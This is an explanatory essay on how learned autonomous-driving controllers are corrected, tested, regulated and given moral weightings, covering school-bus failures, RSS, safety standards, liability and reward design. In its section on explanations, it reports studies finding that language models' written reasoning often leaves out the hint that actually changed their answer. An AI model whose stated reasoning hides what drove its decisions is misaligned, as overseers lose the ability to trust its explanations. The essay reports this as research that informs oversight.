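End-to-end software has no list of priorities to reorder. To look for the cause of a fault, an engineer can replay a recorded scene with one thing changed at a time and see when the planned trajectory changes. If the car drives on whether the bus's lights are red or off, the network probably isn't using them. If it stops for a bus in front but not for one on the other side of the road, the training data may contain too few oncoming buses. The engineer can test such a guess only by changing the data and retraining.

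*Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco* (Niendorf and Agon, 2021) describes how the self-driving company Woven Planet corrected a learned planner by adding training data. The planner was a single network that received a map and the output of a perception system and returned a trajectory. On turns, the car crossed the inner lane boundary and left the road. The team suspected that the training data contained too few turns, and after they added more, the car stayed in its lane. This supports their diagnosis, although they give no failure rates from before and after the change.

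Stopping for school buses is harder to teach by copying drivers. In the January incident, five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus. A network that imitated everyone on that street would mostly learn to keep going. Labels based on crashes wouldn't help, because all six vehicles passed without a collision and would be marked good. A reviewer who knew the law would mark all six bad, but developers would also need recordings of drivers who waited until the lights went off, to show the network what to do instead.

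Five former employees told Reuters that Tesla had specific teams dealing with its system's problems in recognising school buses. The release notes for version 14 of Full Self-Driving, reproduced by Electrek (2025), list improved handling of school buses. Six months later, the notes in Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026) list an "enhanced response" to them. In the later notes, Tesla attributes better handling of small animals to reinforcement learning on harder examples with added rewards, but it doesn't explain the school-bus change. Neither set of notes includes a failure rate, so outsiders can't tell how much either update helped. In May 2026, Reuters still listed stopping for school buses among the system's recent problems.

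Retraining can also disturb behaviour that was fine before, because the same weights affect many decisions. A network that has seen hundreds of new clips of cars waiting for school buses may start waiting behind parked buses with their lights off. Engineers look for such regressions by running the old and new versions through the same scenes. They need to compare the results scene by scene. Suppose the old version passes 9,900 of 10,000 scenes and the new one passes 9,910. The new version might have fixed ten scenes and broken none, or fixed 60 and broken 50. In the second case, the higher total would be a poor reason to release it, especially if the broken scenes involved pedestrians.

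The total count of failures can therefore leave out a lot of information. Former Tesla staff saw the miles between interventions rise and fall from one update to the next, and some of that variation may also have been chance. If each version's figure came from 100 interventions, chance alone could easily produce a 14% difference between two equally good versions. Changes in where people drove would add to the variation.

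Written rules are easier to correct one at a time, and an engineer can state exactly what each correction should do. But Waymo's fault was a side effect of an update, so developers of both rule-based and learned systems need broad regression tests. A school police official complained to The Texas Tribune (2026) that "the Waymos were not learning", whereas human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket. A ticket changes one driver's behaviour, but an update, good or bad, changes the behaviour of the whole fleet of about 3,000 cars.

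### How many miles would prove that a car is safe?

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove their safety. *Driving to Safety* takes the US death rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, as the standard to meet. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile, then

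P(no deaths in n miles) = e^(−r × n).

To have 95% confidence that a fleet's rate is below the human one, we need a test that a fleet with the human rate would pass at most 5% of the time. Setting the probability to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = −ln(0.05) / r = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. If one person died during the test, the distance required for the same confidence would rise to about 435 million miles. Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles to show reliably that it is 20% safer than human drivers.

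These figures also hold only if r stays the same throughout, and a software update may change it. Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week in late 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. At that rate, they drove roughly 14 million miles in the seven weeks or so that the August release was in broad use before the correction began to replace it. That is about a twentieth of the distance needed. Waymo could count earlier miles as evidence for a new version only if it assumed that the update had not made the cars more dangerous. That will often be true of a small change, but the change to Waymo's prediction method shows why a developer can't take it for granted.

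Testing a correction takes much less driving when the error is more frequent. Suppose a car without the correction illegally passes one in 100 stopped school buses. By the same formula, about 300 encounters without a violation would give 95% confidence that the new rate is lower. A developer could arrange 300 encounters in a few weeks, but they would have to resemble those on the road. School Transportation News reports that in early December 2025 the Austin district lent Waymo seven school buses and a parking lot to test two cars. Such a test can check whether the software recognises different buses, but it probably wouldn't have revealed that a remote agent might give the wrong answer on a busy street in January.

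Simulation can run many more encounters. Its role is easiest to see if we write the crash rate as

crashes per mile = sum over situations of (how often each arises per mile × chance of a crash when it does).

A simulator can estimate the second factor for situations that developers have included. It can also repeat the same scenes for every new version, which makes it very good at catching regressions. Estimates of the first factor have to come from real roads. Road testing is also the main way to discover situations that nobody included, and to check whether simulated cameras and road users behave like real ones. A simulator that always supplied the correct reply from remote assistance could not reproduce the January incident.

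### What a safety layer guarantees

Developers can avoid relying entirely on the learned policy by adding a safety layer, separate software that blocks or changes the policy's output. Woven Planet's planner had a safety layer with a small set of written rules. If the network chose to stop too close to a red traffic light, the rules moved the stopping point back to a minimum distance. Niendorf and Agon explain that these rules let them guarantee certain behaviours while they kept improving the network.

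Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is more ambitious. It defines a minimum following distance by assuming the worst. The car ahead brakes as hard as it can. The car behind accelerates for the whole of its response time, and only then brakes at a moderate rate. The minimum distance is

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_r) − v_f² / (2 × b_f).

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's highest acceleration, b_r is the braking the rear car can be relied on to achieve, and b_f is the hardest braking expected of the front car. A negative result counts as zero.

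Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² behind and 8 m/s² ahead. The terms are:

- distance covered at the original speed during the response: 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres
- extra distance from accelerating: ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 0.25 metres
- distance the rear car needs to stop from its new speed of 21 m/s: 21² / 8 = 55.1 metres
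- distance the front car travels while stopping: 20² / 16 = 25 metres

The minimum is therefore 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If a learned policy's output would bring the car closer than this, the layer brakes instead. As long as the assumptions hold, the rear car can't hit the front one, whatever the network outputs. This mathematical guarantee is stronger than any that test driving could provide.

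But the assumptions may be wrong. If a wet road reduces the rear car's braking from 4 to 3 m/s², the minimum safe gap is actually 59 metres. A car following at 41 metres would still pass the layer's check and, in the worst case, hit the stopped car at about 10 m/s. An engineer can allow for rain by choosing a lower braking figure, but then the car always keeps a longer gap, and other drivers will keep pulling into it.

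Errors in perception are harder to allow for. If the front car is travelling at 15 m/s but the sensors measure 20, the true minimum distance is 51 metres, while the layer still enforces 40. If the perception system misses the car altogether, there is no distance to check, and the layer allows a plan to drive into it. If the system detects a vehicle that isn't there, the layer brakes unnecessarily, which may surprise the driver behind. The guarantee therefore covers planning and control but not detection, unless the layer has sufficiently independent sensors.

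A following-distance rule wouldn't make a car stop for a school bus either, because a car can pass an oncoming bus in the next lane without coming too close to it. A safety layer would need a separate written rule to remain stopped while the red lights flash, and a perception system that recognises them. Waymo's remote agent in effect backed up that recognition, but the car's stop depended on a single answer from the agent.

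### What the standards ask for

Three documents set out what developers should do about such weaknesses. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a camera that works as designed may still fail to show a stop arm against a low sun. Under the standard, developers should look for conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the risk from the known ones, and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptably low.

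ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, specifically covers AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for the learned component and specify, check and maintain its data. For a controller trained on good and bad labels, this would mean showing that the records include enough stopped school buses, that reviewers labelled them correctly, and that the test scenes are separate from the training scenes. Developers should also keep monitoring the component after release.

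UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. It lists many topics that the argument must cover, including machine learning and software changes, but sets no maximum crash rate. A developer that updates its network would have to check which parts of the argument still hold.

These standards suit learned controllers because they don't require anyone to read the network's weights as if they were code. But they leave developers a lot of discretion over how much evidence is enough. US federal law doesn't require any of the three, so their influence there depends on companies adopting them voluntarily.

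### Explanations as evidence

A safety case would be easier to make if developers could see why a network produced a particular trajectory. TimesLIVE reports that Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, calls Wayve's software the "most advanced" but finds it "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions".

Some recent driving models produce written reasons. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, from October 2025, generates a short explanation along with each trajectory. NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to make the explanation and trajectory agree, and reported a 37% improvement in consistency. An explanation such as "stopping for the school bus" is useful if the car does stop. But the text can match the action without having caused it, and training that rewards agreement doesn't rule this out.

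Experiments on language models give reason for caution, because they show that fluent reasoning can leave out what determined the answer. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers added hints to test questions and looked at cases where the hint changed a model's answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%. These models are now old and neither was built to drive, so the percentages may not carry over to current driving models.

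Developers can test whether a model's explanation affects its driving by editing the explanation. If they change "the bus is loading children" to "the bus is parked and empty" and the planned trajectory stays the same, the text probably wasn't guiding the driving. The test is worth running on TakeVLA, the model trained on examples in which a program took over the driving, because it was designed so that its text would influence its actions. An explanation that passes can help engineers find a fault, but they still have to test whether the car stops.

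The question that Waymo's software sent to its remote agent is more useful as evidence than most generated explanations, because the record shows the question, the agent's reply and what the car did next. An end-to-end developer could add similar records at important points, although a network with no separate step for recognising bus signals might be able to drive without using the answer.

### The rules in late 2026

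US regulators mostly act after a car is on the road. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA doesn't approve new driving systems in advance. It can investigate defects and order recalls, and it requires companies to report certain crashes.

The crash reports have large gaps. In a June letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal point out that companies don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports. The rules also leave out near misses and traffic violations, so a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't appear in the data.

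The senators add that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts the details of its reports, claiming they are confidential. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes in the federal filings, again with redactions. A system may have been engaged without causing the crash, and outsiders can't investigate further without the missing details.

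NHTSA had four active investigations into Tesla's driver-assistance systems in May 2026, according to Reuters. One concerns cars that ran red lights or turned into oncoming traffic. Ott reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that it covers 2.9 million vehicles and that the agency was examining 62 complaints by December 2025. Others concern failures in fog or sun glare and whether the changes Tesla made to Autopilot in a 2023 recall were sufficient.

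On 3 September 2026, Tesla put its first Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how the company had certified them (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In October the agency began to evaluate a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four reports and no crashes, so the evidence for the allegation is still thin.

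European regulators require approval before sale. Under a 2022 EU regulation, the manufacturer of a fully automated vehicle must document its safety case, let authorities audit its safety management, pass tests and report on the vehicles in service. The EU's AI Act leaves most requirements for cars to vehicle law. Many countries outside the US apply UN rules for automated lane keeping and driver assistance. The UN's vehicle-rules forum scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving, also based on safety cases, audits and monitoring.

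Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires authorised self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government planned to allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and bring the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027. The Act leaves regulators with the problem Kalra and Paddock identified. They have to decide whether a car meets the standard long before it has driven far enough to prove it.

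### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap. He started from the principle that we can fairly hold someone responsible for a machine's action only if they could foresee and control it. A machine that learns from experience changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its user can foresee everything it will do. There may then be nobody we can fairly hold responsible. Matthias thought society must either give up such machines or accept the gap.

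Most driving controllers only partly fit his description. Developers train a network, freeze its weights, test it and release it, so the car doesn't change its policy on the road. They still can't predict every response, but they choose when to release or withdraw each version.

People can also be responsible for a risk without being able to predict the exact event. Waymo's engineers may have had no reason in August 2025 to expect that a new prediction method would send cars past school buses. By late November they knew it had happened repeatedly. The Austin district asked the company to keep its cars off the road during school travel hours, and Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its recent corrections were sufficient. That judgement may have been reasonable, given the company's overall safety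 record, but identifiable people made it knowing the relevant facts, so they can answer for it in a way that nobody could for the first, unexpected case.

Operators can share responsibility too. The remote agent gave a wrong answer, but Waymo decided how to present the question and let one reply move the car. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Remote agents risk this, as do drivers a company asks to supervise a car that almost never needs them. Labellers have even less control, because one label has a tiny effect on a network and the labeller may only have followed instructions.

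Another reply is to share the cost of crashes without looking for a culprit. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin suggested in 2015 that everyone who uses autonomous cars could share responsibility for the risk through a tax or compulsory insurance. This would compensate victims, but it wouldn't satisfy people who want somebody to be punished, because an insurer that pays for a crash has done nothing wrong. John Danaher predicted in 2016 that people who want punishment would often find no suitable target.

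Matthias's argument is therefore much weaker when applied to compensation than to blame. Legislators can decide who pays and require companies to keep records and explain what happened. If a careful developer's car causes harm that nobody could have foreseen, there may be nobody to blame. The same can happen with engineered software or a broken axle, though learned controllers probably make such cases more common.

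### A British statute and a Florida verdict

Some laws already partly settle who is responsible. Texas treats the owner of an automated driving system as its operator under traffic law, so the Austin police could cite Waymo even though no one was in the driver's seat. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. It also lets courts presume a defect when the technology is so complex that proving one would be excessively difficult for the victim.

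Britain has gone further in deciding responsibility in advance. Under a 2018 law, if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The 2024 Act adds an authorised self-driving entity, normally the manufacturer or software developer, which answers to the regulator for how the car drives. The person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for how the system drives while it is engaged, but must take over when the system properly signals them to. Special inspectors can investigate incidents to find their causes without assigning blame.

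In the American case, a driver using Autopilot in Florida in 2019 bent down to look for his phone. His Tesla ran through a junction and hit a parked car, killing a 22-year-old woman and severely injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025, a jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million and ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million of that plus $200 million in punitive damages, a total of $243 million. Reuters reports that Tesla has appealed.

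The jury could divide the responsibility without establishing why the software chose a particular action. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and exaggerated what it could do. Both arguments were about decisions made by people, so the responsibility gap hardly arose. But the verdict came more than six years after the crash, and the appeal could still overturn or reduce it.

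A victim of an authorised self-driving car in Britain should be paid sooner, because the insurer can't wait for a court to decide whether the driver or the software was at fault. But the Act wouldn't have protected the Florida driver. Autopilot required his constant supervision, so British law would have treated him as the driver. Tesla customers who use Full Self-Driving under supervision are in the same position. The clearest rules on responsibility apply only to cars that drive themselves. Most owners have supervised systems, for which courts still have to divide the blame between a company and an inattentive driver.

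## Where do moral judgements enter?

Courts and insurers deal with responsibility after a crash, but long before that, someone has decided how much danger the car may create and for whom. If people only have to label examples of driving as good or bad, then the reviewers make all of those decisions through their labels, and the rest of the work is technical.

### A death and a scraped bumper

Suppose a car must choose between a manoeuvre with a 1% risk of killing someone and one with a 2% risk of scraping a bumper. Reviewers label every death and every scrape bad, and everything else good. A policy that minimises the chance of a bad label will choose the manoeuvre that may kill, because 1% is less than 2%. The reviewers made no mistakes, and more records would only reinforce this choice.

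Developers can repair this by giving each kind of harm a severity weight and training the policy to minimise

expected harm = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × its weight).

If a scrape has a weight of 1 and is twice as likely as a death, the policy will risk the scrape whenever a death weighs more than 2. Hardly anyone would object to that, but the exact weight matters in less obvious cases. Suppose the car can avoid a 20% risk of a scrape by accepting a one-in-10,000 risk of a death. If a death has a weight of 1,000, its expected harm is 0.1, less than the scrape's 0.2, so the policy accepts the risk of a death. If a death has a weight of one million, its expected harm is 100, so the policy risks the scrape instead. Developers can't learn which weight to use from good-or-bad marks, since a death and a scrape get the same mark.

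Preference pairs would show that people consider a death worse than a scrape, but not how much worse. To measure that, developers could ask people about gambles. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard method, which is to find the probability at which a person is indifferent between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble. If someone is indifferent between a guaranteed scrape and a one-in-a-million risk of a death, then that person considers a death a million times as bad as a scrape. But people don't always answer such questions consistently. In *The folly of trolleys*, a Brookings Institution essay, Roff (2018) cites the Allais and Ellsberg paradoxes, in which people's choices between gambles contradict the theory behind this method.

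Another option is to express every harm in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, a figure agencies use to weigh costs against small risks of death. If a bumper costs $1,000 to repair, the 1% risk of a death has an expected cost of $116,000 and the 2% risk of a scrape costs $20. Knox and colleagues find this approach promising because some harms already have an accepted price. But somebody still has to decide whether to use that price, and whether a bystander's life should count for more than that of a passenger who chose to ride.

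Reviewers could judge decisions instead of outcomes. A reviewer who knew the risks would mark a manoeuvre with a 1% risk of a death bad and one with a 2% risk of a scrape good, and so weigh a death against a scrape without stating a number. But reviewers can't see the difference between a 1% risk and a 0.01% risk in a video clip. And if a lorry is already sliding towards the car, every available manoeuvre may deserve a bad mark, in which case the marks wouldn't identify the least harmful one. Reviewers could rank the manoeuvres by comparing them in pairs, but that wouldn't help them see the risks.

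### How safe does a trip have to be?

If a controller is trained only to minimise bad labels, its best policy may be to stay parked, because a parked car gets no bad labels. Somebody therefore has to decide how much risk to accept for a completed trip.

Knox and colleagues examined how researchers had made this decision when they wrote rewards for reinforcement learning. They reviewed 19 papers on driving and studied ten in detail. They compared the total reward for a car that stays parked with the total for one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could calculate both totals for nine of the ten papers, and in seven of those the car that crashed earned more.

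A simple invented reward shows how this can happen. Suppose a car earns one point per kilometre and loses three for a crash. On a 10 km trip, a crash halfway gives 5 − 3 = 2 points, while staying parked gives 0. Raising the penalty to 20 corrects the order, because the crash now gives −15. But the car may still crash far too often. If it completes k trips for every crash, its total is

10k + 5 − 20.

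This is zero when k is 1.5. The car has then driven 15 km on successful trips and 5 km on the failed one, so it earns the same reward as a parked car despite crashing once in 20 km. With one point per kilometre, the distance per crash at which the car breaks even always equals the penalty. A designer who sets the penalty at 20 has therefore approved of a car that crashes every 20 km, perhaps without realising it. Allowing no more than one crash per million kilometres requires a penalty of a million.

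Knox and colleagues calculated the break-even distance for all nine papers. Even under the strictest reward, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 and still be acceptable. One of the papers was about a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The others were research projects, so the result doesn't show which penalties companies use.

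Low penalties have a practical purpose, because a controller that loses a million points per crash early in training may learn not to move at all. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that can already drive, or raising the penalty gradually to its proper value during training. But a penalty that researchers chose to make training work isn't a considered judgement about how bad a crash is. All eight research teams that described their reward design to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily.

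Choosing what to reward also involves moral judgement. In at least 13 of the 19 papers, the reward included hints about how to drive as well as measures of how the drive went. One reward penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Measures of results can mislead too. If a car earns points in proportion to its progress, a service that always drops passengers off halfway scores the same as one that cancels half its trips before they start and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues say they would much prefer the service that cancels.

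Human labels would prevent the worst of these errors, since no sensible reviewer would rate crashing above staying parked. But a developer who combines labels with a reward for progress has to decide how much weight to give each. In Wayve's 2018 experiment, for example, a car that drove 100 metres before the safety driver had to take over received more reward than one that stayed still, because a takeover stopped the rewards but carried no penalty. This did no harm because the car had a safety driver and was on a private road.

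### Seven decisions outside and around the label

People make moral choices at every stage of building a learned driving system. Engineers who write driving software by hand face a similar choice at each stage.

| Decision | Policy trained on labels | Engineered control software |
|---|---|---|
| Which outcomes to record | Whether logs include another driver's hard braking | Which quantities the planner measures |
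| Where good driving ends | The worst clip that reviewers still mark good | A limit, such as a six-second gap |
| What instructions to give | The labelling guide | The specification for programmers |
| Which cases get attention | Clips that developers keep, discard or repeat | Situations that get a rule, and faults that engineers fix first |
| How much each harm counts | Weights on the labels, or in the reward | Weights in the planner's scoring formula |
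| What to forbid outright | The safety layer | The safety layer, or limits in the planner |
| When to release | The failure rate that managers accept | The failure rate that managers accept |

Choosing which outcomes to record can determine how a case is labelled before a reviewer sees it, as when the log of the left turn leaves out the van's braking. Knox and colleagues cite earlier AI safety work for the general point that leaving an outcome out of a reward amounts to being indifferent to it.

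How often a clip is repeated in the training data can matter as much as its label. Suppose a developer has 1,000 clips of drivers squeezing past a cyclist and 100 of drivers waiting behind, and reviewers mark all of them good. A policy that copies them will wait about 9% of the time. If the developer includes each waiting clip ten times, the policy will wait 50% of the time, although no label has changed. An engineer would make the same decision by setting the minimum width for overtaking.

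The safety layer contains similar choices, such as the assumed braking rate in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The decision to release the car needs no labels, but managers still accept a remaining risk on behalf of everyone who shares the road with it, as Waymo did when it kept its cars running during school travel hours in Austin.

Moral judgement enters at other points besides the labelling. Hand-written software requires such choices too, and training on labels mostly changes who makes them. An engineer who once chose a six-second gap now has less influence, while reviewers and the people who select clips have more.

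### Speeding as a low priority

The former labellers who spoke to Reuters said Tesla's engineers gave speeding a low priority. That priority may have mattered more than the labels. Tesla had also introduced a more aggressive driving setting called "Mad Max". One employee said labellers then saw cars regularly exceed speed limits by 20 to 30 miles per hour. Another reported a car doing 60 in a 25 mph zone. At that speed, a car carries nearly six times as much energy into a crash as it would at the limit.

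Even if labellers had marked every one of those clips bad, it might have had little effect, because the next version may be trained on other problems if no engineer starts a project on speeding. Tesla's engineers may have had reasons for their priorities. Near misses with children are more urgent, and a car that goes slightly over the limit to match traffic may be safer than one that everybody overtakes. But neither reason would justify driving at 60 mph in a 25 mph zone. The labellers' accounts don't establish how often cars reached such speeds.

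"Mad Max" also lets the car's owner make part of the decision. The owner saves time, while people on the pavement bear much of the extra risk. A hand-written planner could allow just as much speeding, but it would probably contain a number for how far the car may exceed the limit, which a regulator could ask to see and order the company to lower.

In *Article 39*, a web page about Full Self-Driving and the UN rules for driver assistance, Tesla says its network imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans" and argues that such a system is incompatible with traditional rules. InsideEVs reports Elon Musk's claim that no line of code in version 12 tells the car to stop at a stop sign or give cyclists room. If so, Tesla decides how much room a cyclist deserves when it chooses which drivers count as high quality, and that choice is harder for outsiders to examine than a line of code.

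Outside attention can also affect which faults a company corrects. While investigating cars that ran red lights with Full Self-Driving engaged, NHTSA found that several incidents had happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland. The agency understands that Tesla has since taken action there. Fixing a known danger is right, but a similar intersection that the police haven't reported may have to wait.

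### Asking the public

People outside Tesla also have an interest in how its cars drive. Knox and colleagues list passengers, cyclists, pedestrians, residents and regulators. They found no established way to measure how well a reward serves all these people. One proposal is to ask the public and have a program combine the answers.

The best-known attempt is the Moral Machine, a website created by researchers at the MIT Media Lab. According to *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017), each session presents a visitor with 13 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed and it must sacrifice one of two groups. The visitor picks the outcome they prefer. The groups are drawn from 20 kinds of characters, including children, doctors, athletes and dogs. They may be passengers or pedestrians, and the pedestrians may be crossing legally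 or illegally.

By the time the main results appeared in 2018, the site had collected nearly 40 million answers. Participants worldwide tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and younger people over older ones (LaCroix, 2022, *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*). They were volunteers with internet access, so the pattern may not hold for people who rarely go online.

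Noothigattu and colleagues turned 18.3 million of these comparisons, from 1.3 million people, into a system that could choose for a car. They intended it only for emergencies in which every technical way out has failed and the law gives no answer. For each voter, the system estimates a weight for each feature of an outcome, such as the number of people or whether they were crossing legally. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results gives the outcome a value. The model then assumes that

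P(voter prefers outcome A to outcome B) = Φ(value of A − value of B),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 0.2 gives about 58%. The system averages the weights of all the voters, and in an emergency it picks the outcome with the highest value under the averaged weights.

This averaging also involves a moral choice, because it lets strong preferences outweigh weak ones. Suppose three people vote on whether to spare a passenger or a pedestrian. Two favour the passenger by 0.2 each, and one favours the pedestrian by 1. The average favours the pedestrian by 0.2, although a majority would have spared the passenger. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that all the common voting rules accept the same winner once there is a single set of weights, but their proof doesn't cover the averaging that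 comes before. There are good arguments for counting the strength of a preference, but nobody asked the voters whether to do so.

In 3,000 test cases with two possible outcomes, the averaged model made the same choice as a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time, and with ten outcomes, 95.1% of the time. Averaging therefore rarely changes the choice, but the individual models may still not represent the voters correctly, since each person answered only about 14 questions. In a test on simulated voters, the system picked the right winner 84.3% of the time when each voter had answered 30 questions.

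### What a survey can settle

LaCroix objects that the Moral Machine survey measures what people think and that researchers then treat the results as showing what is right. He also thinks they have misunderstood the purpose of such dilemmas. The survey is modelled on the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Philosophers change the details of such cases to find out which features alter people's intuitions. The cases are designed to have no correct answer, so they can't be used to test whether a car is ethical.

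He grants that someone who doesn't believe in moral facts could regard public acceptance as the nearest thing to ethical behaviour. But he objects that researchers often present survey results as more than a measure of public acceptance. He fears that companies will one day call a car ethical because it scores well on a set of dilemmas.

This objection is strong against treating the majority's answer as correct, but weaker against a modest use of public opinion, in which voters choose among policies that are all defensible. Somebody has to choose, and a large survey may be fairer than leaving the choice to a few engineers. But the survey's results also reflect its designers' ethical choices, not only the public's values. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that the Moral Machine leaves out race and ethnicity. The omission is easy to defend, but it is still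 an ethical choice. Noothigattu and colleagues themselves ask whether gender and profession should help determine who lives.

Roff objects that the trolley problem misdescribes driving. The bystander makes one decision and knows exactly what will follow, whereas a car makes a long series of decisions with incomplete information about its surroundings, and each one only changes the probability of various outcomes. To teach a car what to do in a trolley case, developers would have to simulate such cases hundreds or thousands of times and specify the right answer beforehand. She extends this point to ordinary training data, because classifying examples as good or bad presupposes that people have settled what the right action was, and often they haven't.

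The philosopher Patrick Lin, whom Roff quotes, defends such thought experiments as a way to test principles, for instance whether numbers matter. He adds that programmers, unlike a driver in an emergency, have time to get the answer right.

Both have a point, because principles of this kind also apply to everyday driving, where there is no dilemma. Suppose a car passes a cyclist on a narrow road with oncoming traffic. Leaving the cyclist another half metre lowers the risk of hitting them from three in a million to one in a million, but raises the risk of hitting an oncoming car from one in a million to two in a million. Over ten million such passes, that means 20 fewer collisions with cyclists and 10 more with cars. The total falls, but the car's passengers and the oncoming drivers bear more of the risk.

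Whether that is fair depends on how badly each group is likely to be hurt, and perhaps on who chose to travel by car. The Moral Machine is little help because its dilemmas contain no probabilities or degrees of harm, as Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge. Good-or-bad labels wouldn't settle the question either. Almost every pass ends well in either position, so reviewers might approve both, and the policy would keep whatever position the recorded drivers preferred.

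### The German rules

A government can also give the question to a committee, as Germany did in 2016 when it set up an ethics commission on automated driving. The commission published its rules the following year. For unavoidable accidents, they prohibit any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, so a car that follows them can't give priority to young people even if the public wants it to.

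The commission was less decisive on other questions. Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020) point out in *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* that the commission forbids offsetting victims against one another, but writes in the same rule that programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The rule also forbids those who create the risk from sacrificing people who aren't involved. The commission explains that a car shouldn't save its driver unconditionally, but shouldn't put the driver's wellbeing last either. Awad and colleagues find this vagueness understandable, since the members would have had to stand behind whatever they decided.

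The ban on personal features is easier to apply to engineered software. If the planner receives only each pedestrian's position and speed, it can't take their age into account, although the perception module may still detect some people less reliably than others. A network that plans directly from camera images can use anything they show. If drivers or reviewers treated some pedestrians with more care than others, the network could learn to do the same without anyone intending it. Testers could check for this by simulating the same emergency with different people in the road and comparing the planned trajectories. A difference would reveal a problem, but no finite set of tests could rule one out.

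The rule concerns unavoidable accidents, so a car could still slow down near children because they are more likely to run into the road.

Awad and colleagues propose a way to combine human judgements with readable rules. They describe each case by the duties at stake and use whole numbers to show how far each action fulfils or violates them. People choose the better action in each case, and a program searches for thresholds that reproduce all their choices. In their example, a robot reminds a patient to take medicine and the patient refuses. The program learns that the robot should contact the doctor if accepting the refusal would cause any harm or deprive the patient of a substantial benefit.

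With a rule like this, people don't have to state their principle in advance, and others can read and dispute the result. The method would suit the left turn if people agreed on how much each action endangers the van's driver and how much it delays the passenger. But those scores are moral judgements too, and the program needs them before it can learn anything. It also learns from cases people agree on, so it can't resolve a disagreement by itself.

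### Two raters and a codebook

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, trained a network on human judgements about unavoidable collisions. The network is meant to take over when braking can't prevent a crash, and to choose whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. The 200 scenes were lists of 40 numbers describing speeds, positions and people, so the network never drove a car, even in simulation.

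Some of the labels came from two people with no training in ethics, who compared pairs of actions and said which was more ethical. A scorer learned from their preferences. Success was measured against "correct" answers from a codebook that the research team had written. Under its utilitarian rules, the correct action is the one that injures the fewest pedestrians. Under the rules that the team calls Kantian, after the philosopher Immanuel Kant, the correct action is always to stay on course. A network can follow this rule while ignoring the scene completely, and Mbrice and colleagues treat the Kantian version only as a check that training works.

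The network's choices matched the utilitarian answers in 42.5% of the test scenes when it learned from human preferences, and in up to 90.3% when it learned from a reward written by the team. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters preferred sacrificing the car's occupants over minimising casualties, and that the network learned this preference accurately.

The results don't support such a definite conclusion. Swerving left was the correct answer in half of the 200 scenes, so a network that always swerved left would have scored about 50%. The trained network never swerved left, although it often swerved right. A preference for self-sacrifice doesn't obviously explain why the network avoided only one direction. A fault in training could explain it at least as well, and the team reports that the scorer had overfitted to noise in the preferences. Even if the interpretation is right, it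 describes the preferences of two people, as Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge.

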